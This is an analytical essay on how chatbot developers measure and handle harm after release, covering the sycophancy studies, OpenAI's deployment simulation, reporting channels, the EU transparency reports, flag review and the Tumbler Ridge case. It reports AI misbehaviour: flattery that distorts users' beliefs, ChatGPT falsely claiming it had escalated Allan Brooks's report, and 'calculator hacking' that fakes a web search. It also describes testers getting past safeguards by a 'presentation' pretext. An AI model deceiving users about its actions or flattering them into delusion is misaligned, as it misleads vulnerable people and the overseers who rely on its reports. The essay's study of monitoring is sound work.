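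The results differed in conversations where the harm seemed to have occurred. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-ups than average. Ratings were far below average when Claude had distorted users' actions or value judgements, probably because the signs of these harms often included regret. Training on these ratings would therefore teach a model to avoid only the harm that users recognise, while rewarding harm that they miss.

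This is the most direct evidence from real use that some people reward answers that may harm them, so the simulated users of 2024 were realistic in that respect. It does not show that people liked the harmful part, because each rating applied to a whole conversation, and a user may have clicked thumbs up for useful facts or a kind tone. These users also did not see a more balanced answer that they could have preferred.

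To see how training might act on such preferences, the researchers tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and selected the answers that the preference model scored highest. Selecting more strongly for high scores barely changed how common disempowering answers were. This preference model would therefore have neither amplified nor corrected the fault. However, an average can hide opposite changes, as in Shapira and colleagues' test, where sycophancy rose on some prompts and fell on others.

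In the same rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have begun to leave ratings. The researchers could not check the trend in ordinary conversations because Anthropic keeps those for a limited time. Such limits may leave a developer that defines a new fault unable to find out when it began.

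### How reliable the labels are

All these figures depend on Opus 4.5 rating conversations correctly. To check this, one person rated 50 English conversations on seven measures (the three forms of distortion and four risk factors such as vulnerability). Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale, since a classifier that always answered "mild" would do so in every case except the severe ones. Because only one person rated the conversations, the check also doesn't measure how much people would agree with one another.

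The figures for rare, severe cases are the least certain. A rate of 0.076% means about 1,140 conversations, or roughly 1% of those that passed the first screening. If Opus wrongly rated just 1% of the screened conversations as severe, those mistakes could account for the entire figure, and a check on 50 conversations cannot rule out an error rate that small. The figures could also be too low, because in a test on 5,000 rated conversations, the screening model discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise estimates. The contrast between relationships and software is more reliable because it is large and does not depend on the exact rates.

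The model doing the analysis may also share the fault it is meant to detect. Opus 4.5 judged conversations that were mostly with Sonnet 4.5, another Claude model. If both treat a certain kind of flattery as ordinary kindness, the analysis will not count it. A judge from another company might not solve this, since Hossain and colleagues found that strong models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Human labels can expose a shared fault, but nobody read the raw conversations in the main sample. The 50 conversations that a person labelled came from those that users had rated.

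Anthropic's earlier check on its safety classifiers had a similar weakness. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score conversations for concerning content and compared each cluster's average score with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements showed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged advice on résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. But if Claude and the classifiers overlooked the same thing, the comparison would not reveal it.

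### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many people showed signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT.

| Possible sign | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

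For suicide, the estimate for users includes only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the estimate for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users at the time. With 800 million users, the percentages would correspond to about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups, with some people in more than one group.

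OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and used an automated system to find matching conversations. It warned that the estimates might "change materially" as its methods improved. It also acknowledged the base-rate problem, comparing it to screening for a rare disease, but did not say what share of the detected conversations were real cases or what share of real cases the system missed. The true figures could therefore be well above or below the published ones.

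The estimates describe the state of users, not how ChatGPT affected them. Someone who mentions suicide may have received a good answer, and may have been just as unwell before opening the app. OpenAI reported only that poor answers had become less common since the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August. The New York Times reported that the company was not yet searching for such conversations in the spring, so the October figures cannot be compared with the months of the most sycophantic versions of GPT-4o.

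OpenAI also had the new model's answers graded on conversations chosen for their difficulty. In those about mental health, automated graders found that 92% of answers met OpenAI's standards, up from 27% for the previous GPT-5, which means failures fell by almost nine-tenths. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. These results don't contradict each other, because the new model was compared with a different older model in each case, but a reader who saw only the automated score would expect a much larger improvement than the clinicians observed. The clinicians gave an answer the same verdict only 71% to 77% of the time, and an automated grader cannot be expected to settle the cases on which they disagree.

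### Testing a new model on past conversations

The studies so far measured harm after a model's release. To predict how GPT-5.5 would behave, OpenAI had it rewrite answers in real past conversations, a method the company calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published a detailed account in June 2026. (Two of the researchers, Williams and Carroll, had also worked on the 2024 experiments with simulated users.)

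Researchers cut off recent conversations with an existing model at random points and had the new model write the next answer. An automated audit searched these answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model counted 20 known kinds, such as forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After release, the same grading model counted the known kinds in real conversations, so the researchers could check how well the earlier counts had predicted them. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

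One advantage is that the new model has few signs that it is being tested, so it is less likely to behave better because of the test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or from real use, it correctly identified 99% to 100% of the traditional tests. It classed only about 5% of the simulated conversations as tests, much the same as for real ones.

The simulation predicted large changes well. In 13 cases, a kind of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, while OpenAI's older test, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, did so in seven. The simulation was less accurate on exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it came closer than assuming no change in 11 of the 20 categories, and it had no overall advantage. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in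 which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which better engineering could reduce.

This kind of test could have been useful in April 2025, because a grading model can quickly label enough conversations to detect a small rise in flattery. The grading model need not be very accurate. Suppose the share of flattering answers rises from 10% to 11%, and the model correctly labels 80% of them but wrongly labels 10% of the other answers as flattering. The measured share would then rise from 17% to 17.7%, and about 46,000 labels from each version of the chatbot would be enough to detect this, roughly three times as many as with perfect labelling.

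This works only if the grading model makes the same kinds of mistakes on both versions. If the new version flatters people more subtly, the measured rate could fall while the true rate rises. Checking the forecast after release would not reveal the problem, because the same grading model is used both times. The forecast and the result will agree because both leave out any fault the model fails to detect.

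The simulation also covers only one answer, in a conversation that the older model helped shape. Adding more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary tests. But most of the reality distortion that Sharma and colleagues found worsened over the course of a conversation, so one answer may not show how the conversation would have gone with a more sycophantic model.

A simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a fault that occurs once in 10 million, so OpenAI recommends keeping traditional tests for severe but rare risks. OpenAI could also select the conversations most likely to cause trouble, but it would then have to correct for that selection when estimating how often the fault occurs.

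### Faults that nobody has defined

OpenAI's records contained conversations about suicidal plans before October 2025, but the company could not count them until it decided to look for them and wrote criteria for identifying them.

Automated analysis can help somewhat with this earlier step. Before writing their definitions, Sharma and colleagues had a model summarise how rated conversations affected users' power over their own lives, then clustered the summaries to find common themes. But they had already chosen empowerment as their subject. The automated audit used by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues is more open-ended. It would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which the behaviour first appeared. The researchers showed this in retrospect and for one fairly common fault, so it is limited evidence that the audit would find others.

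*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) proposes having a reasoning model read real conversations and use people's responses to detect that something has gone wrong and work out what it was. This should suit faults that annoy or confuse users, but it is less promising for sycophancy, because satisfied users give the model little to detect. For example, in the Claude conversations where users had come to believe conspiracy theories, some thanked the chatbot for opening their eyes.

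### Privacy, coverage and outside checks

Developers have a reasonable case against having people read more of these conversations. Users tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and Tamkin and colleagues argue that large-scale human reading would invade users' privacy and expose reviewers to distressing material. They also think Anthropic should be open about having a tool like Clio, and they published its design and consulted civil-society groups. They accept that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent or show what users do after they log off, so they recommend combining it with surveys and other research.

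Protecting privacy also reduces coverage. OpenAI's simulations exclude users who have not allowed their data to be used to improve models, along with temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People who are ashamed or afraid may be especially likely to choose a temporary chat, and if so, the sample will contain too few of them.

Annamalai and colleagues tested a local copy of Clio with invented medical conversations and concluded that its layers of protection are not enough to keep users' information private. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring further safeguards. It also commissioned an outside audit, in which the auditors tried to identify users but could not.

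Outsiders cannot repeat most of this research. Sharma and colleagues published their instructions to the models, so another company could make the same count on its own chatbot's conversations, but independent researchers have no access to the original ones. Access widened slightly in August 2026, when Anthropic began a pilot that lets some external researchers study Claude's use, though only through Anthropic's own tool.

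*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers whether outside evaluators could run deployment simulations on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. In tests by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave more in a given category about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is accurate enough for a rough comparison between models, but an outsider still needs the real rate from OpenAI to check whether a particular forecast was right.

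## What happens to users' reports about a chatbot

Large-scale analysis of conversations tends to find faults that the developer has already defined. Users can report new ones and describe what happened after the conversation ended, which the developer cannot see in its logs. For a report to lead to a fix, someone has to read it, recognise that the fault lies in the model, and pass it to staff who can correct it.

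### The reporting channels

The most accessible way to report a problem in ChatGPT starts with the thumbs-down button. According to OpenAI's help page on reporting, the user taps it, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern", and follows the prompts. A user who stops after the first tap leaves only a rating.

Users can also contact OpenAI in several other ways. OpenAI's *Report Content* is a web form for breaches of its usage policies and for illegal content. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* describes a legal notice that Europeans can send under the DSA, the European Union's law on online services, and explains how they can reach customer support. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* gives an email address for people who think the company has penalised them by mistake.

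| Channel | Main purpose | What OpenAI says will happen |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs down, then "Safety or Legal concern" | One answer from ChatGPT | Staff may review it |
| Web form | Policy breaches and illegal content | The sender should get an acknowledgement |
| EU legal notice | Illegal content | Review under the law and OpenAI's policies |
| Support chat or telephone | Any question | A "timely and proportionate" response |
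| Email | Appeals against a penalty | OpenAI may reassess its decision |

OpenAI designed much of this system for material that other people have posted or built. The penalties it lists include closing accounts, disabling shared links, blocking search results, hiding custom versions of ChatGPT (called GPTs) and deleting forum posts, but not changing the model.

OpenAI's web form is poorly suited to complaints about ChatGPT's own answers. OpenAI asks for a link to the content where one is available, but a private conversation has no public link unless the user creates one. It asks people who think something is illegal to name the law if they can, but flattering someone into a delusion may not break any law. If OpenAI acts on a policy breach, it notifies "the content owner", and it is unclear who that is when a chatbot wrote the content.

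OpenAI connects reports with future answers in two statements. According to its help page, a Model Quality team may apply filters or other measures to stop ChatGPT relying on unreliable sources. OpenAI's *The Australian Online Safety Act* commits the company to investigating reports of harmful content and helping prevent "violative URLs or responses" from reaching other users. This commitment covers only answers that break OpenAI's policies, and it has no deadline. The company's target of reviewing some Australian reports within ten business days applies to complaints that OpenAI itself has failed to comply with the law.

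Other developers offer similar channels. Anthropic gives Claude users an email address for safety issues, in addition to the thumbs buttons. Mistral AI is more explicit about training and improvement. According to its *How can I report harmful or illegal content*, users who report an exchange with its chatbot give the company the right to use that exchange to improve its services, for example to stop them generating similar illegal content. This permission doesn't guarantee that the company will use the exchange.

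### Allan Brooks's attempts to report ChatGPT

In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, documents one user's attempts to report a serious fault in ChatGPT. In May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn its most flattering version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. It also told him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that signals from his future self were evidence he could not die. This went on for nearly a month. Brooks later gave Adler the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, and Adler describes what happened when Brooks realised that none of it was true.

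Brooks wanted OpenAI to fix ChatGPT's behaviour for other users, so he first told the chatbot that the conversation had to be reported to the company. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally" and that OpenAI would review it. Brooks asked whether it was telling the truth. ChatGPT assured him that his signs of distress had automatically triggered a critical flag, and that it had manually triggered another. When he asked for an update a few hours later, it told him the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident".

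ChatGPT had made this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler by email that the chatbot cannot send a conversation to a human reviewer or see whether an automated system has flagged one.

The false assurance could have stopped Brooks from pursuing the matter, because a user who believes a report is already under review has no reason to send another. Brooks kept asking questions, but other people may not. Adler mentions another distressed user, who died in April 2025 and had believed ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. Such "reports" exist only as text in a conversation, so the company has no record of them as reports. On this point, Adler mainly suggests that companies train chatbots to be honest about their own abilities and test whether they are.

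Brooks next wrote to OpenAI's support team. He described the episode as deeply troubling, said it had affected him severely, and warned that others might come to harm before they got away. He explained that ChatGPT had encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and to contact the National Security Agency and other government bodies about the weaknesses he thought he had found. He offered the full transcripts.

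After some automated messages, Brooks received a personal reply from OpenAI explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him and manage its stored memories. He answered that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for his case to go to the safety or legal team. OpenAI replied with a general explanation of why chatbots make false statements and advised him to click thumbs down on wrong or otherwise problematic answers. He wrote again with files of excerpts, and OpenAI again did not engage with the details. After several emails, he had no sign that anyone with the power to change ChatGPT had seen his report.

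The advice to click thumbs down was especially unsuited to Brooks's case because a thumbs-down applies to a single answer, and he was complaining about a pattern that had developed over weeks. Even if he had rated every message, a reviewer who opened one of the ratings might have seen only an enthusiastic reply about mathematics or engineering.

OpenAI already had classifiers that could have helped. When Adler ran these publicly available tools on the transcripts, they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so the pattern was detectable, at least by someone who already suspected it. His test doesn't show whether OpenAI was running the classifiers on live conversations in May, or how many harmless conversations they would also have flagged. But the support team could have run them on just the transcripts Brooks was offering, where false alarms would have mattered much less because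 he had already said that something was wrong.

Adler has some sympathy for the support staff. Many of them are not equipped to help users in crisis, and OpenAI receives so many questions that answering each one carefully would be very expensive. One case also cannot show how often serious reports receive such replies. But Brooks wrote clearly, explicitly asked for escalation and offered evidence, so a less articulate person might well have fared worse.

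### A test with 20 reports

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested the web form a few months later. Its researchers created an account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with GPT-5, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. To get past the chatbot's safeguards, they sometimes said the material was for a presentation. On 17 September 2025 they reported the 20 answers they considered most harmful, including a fictional suicide note and guidance on very low-calorie diets, and then watched the girl's inbox for two weeks.

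CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* found that OpenAI's only reply came after seven days and did not identify the report it was answering. The reply offered no next steps and did not address whether OpenAI would stop ChatGPT from producing the kind of answers reported.

The test measured only replies, and OpenAI may have read all 20 reports, including those it didn't answer. It may also have treated them as one case because they came from one account on one day. If the reports had been independent, one reply in 20 would be compatible with a true reply rate of anywhere from under 1% to about 25%. They were not independent, so the range is wider. CCDH also chose which answers to report, and OpenAI's reviewers might have judged some of them acceptable. Still, a child or parent who had sent these reports would not have known whether anyone had read them.

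### Millions of support tickets

OpenAI receives millions of support tickets a year. On 29 September, three days before Adler published his account of Brooks, the company described how it analyses them (OpenAI, 2025). Its dashboards had shown broad trends without explaining them, and a detailed analysis took a data scientist weeks, so it built a research assistant. Classifiers sort the tickets into product areas and themes, and GPT-5 summarises the raw text and writes reports in reply to questions such as "What's driving support tickets this quarter?"

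After the launch of GPT-5, the tool gave product teams summaries of users' feedback within days instead of weeks. When business customers were slow to adopt connectors, which link ChatGPT to other software, the tool traced the problem to a bug in the set-up process. It also revealed complaints about delays in generating images.

All of OpenAI's examples concern products. Molly Jackman, the company's head of business data, hopes that customers' views will also change "policies, and practices". Nothing in the design prevents safety staff from using the assistant, but the post doesn't mention reports of psychological harm or dangerous advice, or any procedure for sending an individual ticket to the safety team.

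Summaries by theme also tend to miss rare, serious complaints. Suppose OpenAI receives 3 million tickets a year and 300 of them describe serious psychological harm. That is one ticket in 10,000, so these reports would not appear in a summary of the main reasons for tickets unless someone asked about them specifically.

If someone did ask, the work would be manageable. Suppose the assistant finds 90% of the 300 serious tickets and wrongly selects 0.1% of the others. It would return about 3,270 tickets a year, of which only 8% would be serious. The share was the same in the earlier example of a classifier applied to a billion conversations a week, but that would have required about 3,000 reviewers. Here, one person reading nine tickets an hour could finish the week's 63 in a day. There are far fewer user reports than conversations, so a shortage of reviewers is a weaker excuse for missing the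 serious ones.

The assistant's accuracy is hard to judge. At first, operations staff sorted tickets by hand and data scientists built separate models for comparison. OpenAI says the results "lined up", but it gives no error rates, sample sizes or separate results for rare themes. A tool can be accurate about common complaints, such as login problems, and still misfile most of the unusual ones.

Later, managers compared the assistant's findings with what they were already hearing from customers and trusted the assistant more when the two matched. This is a reasonable check for familiar problems but less helpful for new ones. A manager who has never heard of users developing delusions has nothing to compare such a finding with and may take it for an error. The first reply to Brooks, about names and memory settings, also shows how support can mistake a safety report for a question about personalisation.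 If the ticket classifiers make the same mistake, they will count the report under the wrong theme, and GPT-5 may leave it out of summaries of safety problems.

### The European transparency reports

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to publish yearly reports on content moderation, including the notices they receive, how long they take to handle them, and their use of automated tools and human moderators. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary publishes the counts for ChatGPT in standard spreadsheets, with a written explanation. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* applies to ChatGPT, its search feature, GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. Authorities in EU member states sent OpenAI no orders under the DSA to remove content or provide information in 2025, or in the part of 2024 that the previous report covers.

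The reports use several familiar words in unfamiliar ways, which makes the counts easy to misread:

- **Notices:** OpenAI counts each one under the category that the sender chose, even if reviewers later decided that it belonged elsewhere. The count therefore shows what people alleged. If reviewers find no violation, they close the notice without further action.
- **Complaints:** These are challenges to moderation decisions, for example from someone whose account OpenAI has closed. Brooks's complaint to support would not count as one.
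- **Suspensions:** OpenAI includes warnings to users under the heading for suspension of service. It may also count several actions against one piece of content.

The handling times need particular care. For each broad category, OpenAI takes the median time for every subcategory and then reports the median of those medians, without allowing for the number of notices in each. Suppose a category has three subcategories. One receives 1,000 notices and has a median time of 200 hours. The other two receive five notices each, with medians of one and two hours. OpenAI would report two hours for the category, although about half of all the people who sent notices waited more than eight days. (A reported time of "0 Hours" means up to half an hour.)

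According to the written part of the report for 2024, OpenAI used classifiers to check shared conversations and GPTs for content such as harassment and self-harm, and it could remove GPTs automatically. An automated system also tracked each account's violations and sent warnings. People usually reviewed the individual violations that could lead to an account's closure, and they also handled appeals.

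OpenAI cited a 42% improvement in its moderation model on an internal test as evidence of accuracy. The figure is relative, so readers can't tell from it how often the model was wrong before or after the improvement. It also concerns the detection of prohibited content and doesn't measure how accurately staff judged users' reports.

Anthropic publishes a comparable report for Claude.ai, the *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which covers May to December 2025 and only the features within the law's scope. Anthropic says the standard format is "not always suitable" for a service like Claude. It lists user reports and automated detection as its two ways of finding violations, and the penalties it describes apply to accounts and to links in search results. It describes the training that makes Claude's answers safer as relevant background, and says this training also applies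 to parts of the service outside the law's scope.

The two companies' reports are hard to compare because they cover different periods and features. OpenAI also warns that such data may not be comparable across services, or even from one year to the next. Outside the European reports, Anthropic has published figures of 690,000 banned accounts and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025, but these describe how it polices users rather than how it handles their reports about the chatbot.

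The DSA defines a hosting service as one that stores information that users provide and ask it to store. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT meets this definition because it stores users' prompts and the GPTs they build. They also consider it a search engine, and argue that once it has enough users in the EU, OpenAI should have to assess and reduce the risks of both roles. An answer that the model writes for one person fits the definition of hosted content less easily, which may be one reason why the reports focus so much on accounts, links and GPTs.

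The European rules are about to become stricter for ChatGPT. Its search feature averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025 and about 185.6 million a year later, far above the 45 million threshold for the law's strictest duties. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* gives January 2027 as the deadline for compliance. OpenAI will then have to assess systemic risks from ChatGPT's "design or functioning", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Those risks could include sycophancy, which would not show up in a count of illegal-content notices.

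### The missing figures

OpenAI can count reports precisely when it has to. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports that the company sent to the American clearinghouse for reports of child exploitation in the first half of 2026. It also lists 620 government requests for information about users, 146 for the content of their accounts and 28 emergency requests. The page has no figure for people who reported that ChatGPT had deceived them, encouraged a delusion or given them dangerous advice.

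The European categories do not separate complaints about the model's answers from complaints about other content. A notice about self-harm might concern a forum post, a GPT that another user built, or an answer that ChatGPT wrote, and only the last is evidence of a fault in the model. Many serious complaints also arrive as support tickets, as Brooks's did, and OpenAI has published no breakdown of those.

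OpenAI has not said how many reports about the model's behaviour a person reads. An acknowledgement shows only that a report has arrived, and a short handling time may mean that reviewers decided quickly or that software closed the case. To assess the process, outsiders would need to know how many reports staff read in full, how many they passed to people who work on the model, and how long each step took.

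The number of reports that lead to a change is also missing, and would be the hardest to calculate. One report might prompt an investigation, hundreds might contribute to a single correction, and some faults disappear when the company replaces a model for other reasons. OpenAI could still publish examples, with the dates when it received the first report, confirmed the fault and corrected it. Companies that run computer networks commonly publish such timelines after an outage.

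Complaints contributed to a quick rollback in April 2025, but those users were publicly mocking a fault that anyone could reproduce. Brooks was reporting a private conversation. He wrote to OpenAI mainly to protect other people, but he could not learn from anything the company publishes whether his report had done so.

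## Flagged conversations and the people who read them

Allan Brooks had to realise for himself that something was wrong before he could report ChatGPT. A flag does not require the user to notice a problem, but someone usually still has to read the flagged conversation and decide what to do.

Two groups of people read ChatGPT users' conversations for a living, and news reports tend to call both "human reviewers". Investigators read flagged conversations and decide what to do about the user, which can mean closing the account or calling the police. Contractors read conversations OpenAI has selected for improving its models, and rate the answers ChatGPT might give. Their ratings help shape the model that everyone uses, whereas an investigator's decision affects one user.

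### What happens to a flag

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company finds and reviews flagged conversations. Software scans conversations and account behaviour with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and tools that recognise known harmful files. When it flags something, a trained reviewer reads the exchange and the surrounding conversation and looks for patterns over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, give it low priority, find that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for deeper investigation. Staff who investigate further assess the risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people.

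These outcomes all concern the user. The reviewer decides whether the user broke a rule or might commit violence. In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention a separate decision about whether ChatGPT answered badly. Someone like Brooks, who had broken no obvious rule and threatened nobody, would presumably count as low risk, however harmful ChatGPT's answers were.

This focus on users suits the work OpenAI's investigators have done the longest. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024. OpenAI said it looks for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which investigators traced some AI-written social media posts to a much broader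 operation, which included a website of copied academic work and an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. OpenAI banned the accounts. A ban makes sense when the user is the source of the harm, but it doesn't fix a fault in the chatbot's answers that could affect other users.

OpenAI has also treated danger to others differently from danger to the user. Its *Helping people when they need it most* describes training ChatGPT to direct suicidal users to professional help, while plans to harm other people are sent to human review. OpenAI made an exception for teenagers in September 2025. Its *Building towards age prediction* (2025) puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and allows for contacting the police in rare cases of acute distress. Parents who link their account to their child's can also receive an alert if software and human reviewers detect signs of such distress,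 but they can't see the conversation.

### How long a flag may wait

In autumn 2026, an investigation by The Observer and Tortoise reported a former OpenAI investigator's account of a months-long backlog of flagged conversations. In one case, nobody read the conversation until after the date the user had named in it. Sources' estimates of the team's size ranged from 12 to 60 people.

The backlog is the most serious of these claims and has the weakest support, because it rests on one anonymous former employee, who may have known only one queue or one bad period. The estimates of the team's size differ by a factor of five, perhaps because some sources counted only the specialists who handle threats and others counted everyone who opens a flag. OpenAI could settle both questions, but its April account doesn't give the number of reviewers, the number of flags or the waiting times.

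The team is small even at the higher estimate. At the nine conversations an hour assumed in the earlier examples, 12 people could read about 4,300 conversations a week and 60 could read about 21,600. A proper investigation takes much longer than the seven minutes or so that this rate allows for each conversation. Delay also matters more for threats than for most other abuse. If investigators reach a spammer's account two months late, they can still stop the next two months of spam, but a threat may be tied to a date that passes before they reach it.

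An outside test of the parental alerts gives some indirect evidence about delay. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families, examined ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI had announced in August 2026. According to the L.A. Times article *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), testers opened more than a dozen accounts registered to 13- to 17-year-olds and spent up to an hour on each discussing suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Only a handful of alerts reached the parents' accounts. Clinicians who read the conversations found much of what ChatGPT told users in crisis "clinically sound", but ChatGPT often failed to refer those users to professional help.

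OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have taken place before it had finished activating the parental controls. If so, many of the missing alerts are not evidence of how well its reviewers worked. According to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*, Common Sense Media found that alerts often arrived late or not at all. OpenAI's explanation accounts less well for the late alerts, because the feature must have been on by the time an account produced one. It is unclear whether these alerts were waiting for a person or the software was slow to flag the conversations. OpenAI could find out by checking when it flagged each conversation and when a reviewer opened it.

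### When to call the police

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's staff disagreed about what to do after reading a worrying conversation. According to Mint's summary of the report, employees from investigations, operations, product policy and legal met in the summer of 2025 to work out criteria for contacting the police, and discussed about ten cases. OpenAI was then referring roughly 15 to 30 cases a year, and the investigators wanted to refer far more. The legal team argued that users deserved more privacy, a view Sam Altman had reportedly also expressed inside the company.

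OpenAI contacted the police about a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting. In another case, a teenager in Texas came home from school and acted out fantasies with ChatGPT about attacking his teachers and classmates. He had uploaded pictures of himself with a gun and a map of the school. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him. Employees knew of no violence he had committed since.

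OpenAI argues that too many referrals would do harm of their own, since an unannounced police visit can be very distressing for a young person and the family. This is a serious argument, and a simple calculation shows what it depends on. Let *p* be the probability that a user will attack someone, *B* the good that a referral would do in that case, and *C* the harm it would do if the user was never going to act. A referral does more good than harm on average if

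*p* · *B* > (1 − *p*) · *C*,

which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose that preventing an attack is worth 1,000 times as much as avoiding one needless police visit, and that a referral would always prevent the attack. OpenAI should refer anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of attacking. If everyone referred had exactly that chance, the police would visit about 1,000 harmless people for each dangerous one. If referring a would-be attacker prevents the attack only one time in ten, the expected benefit is a tenth as large and the threshold rises to about 1%.

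Both sides of the dispute can therefore accept the same reasoning but disagree about the numbers. Investigators who have read a frightening conversation may think of the possible victims, while lawyers may also consider other harms, such as users no longer confiding in ChatGPT if they think it might lead to a police visit. A threshold this low is also hard to apply, because readers can rarely tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk in a transcript. Many people write violent fiction or say things in anger that they do not mean.

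### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a user in British Columbia who had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the conversations, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The managers decided against it. OpenAI closed the account, and a spokeswoman later said the user's activity had not met the company's standard for a referral, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

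According to the police, the user, then aged 18, killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge on 10 February 2026 and then killed herself. The victims were five pupils and a teacher at a school, and her mother and half-brother at home. Ten days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her without referring her to the police.

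The software had found the conversations, and employees had read them and recognised a possible danger, so a shortage of reviewers does not explain this case. A larger team might have read the conversations sooner, but it would have taken the same question to the same managers. As with the flattering version of GPT-4o two months earlier, some of the people who had examined the evidence were more worried than the people who made the decision.

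Monitoring failed later on. The user opened a second account after the ban and continued to talk to ChatGPT, as OpenAI has acknowledged and OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports. So the ban did not even keep her off the service. It may also have given the managers the impression that they had dealt with the problem, when her intentions, whatever they were, did not depend on having an account.

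One should be careful about judging the decision by its outcome. In June, hers was one of several alarming cases the managers were looking at, and the Texas teenager had uploaded photographs and a map. A rule strict enough to exclude him would probably have excluded her as well. No one can know what a referral would have achieved, since the attack came eight months later. The police might have visited, found no grounds to act and left, or they might have connected the report with other warnings, such as her alleged simulation of a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox.

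Canadian leaders responded by calling for new rules on how AI companies handle potential threats, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*. Families of the victims have sued OpenAI, and British Columbia sued in September 2026. The province wants the company to pay for rebuilding the school and for mental health services, and to release the conversations. If a court orders their release, outsiders will be able to judge for the first time how clear the warning was. Altman apologised in a letter to the community for not alerting the police.

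### Referrals since the shooting

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to name a target, a method and a time before staff can judge a risk to be credible and imminent. The company has said it would have referred the Tumbler Ridge user under its current rules. It also says it tries to stop banned users from opening new accounts.

The number of referrals has risen steeply. In a post on 30 October 2026, OpenAI said it had made over 200 in the third quarter, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). At that pace it would make more than 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the 15 to 30 that The Wall Street Journal reported. The comparison is rough because the Journal's figure came from people familiar with the company, who may not have counted the same things as OpenAI. ChatGPT may also have had more users by then.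 Still, differences in counting are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

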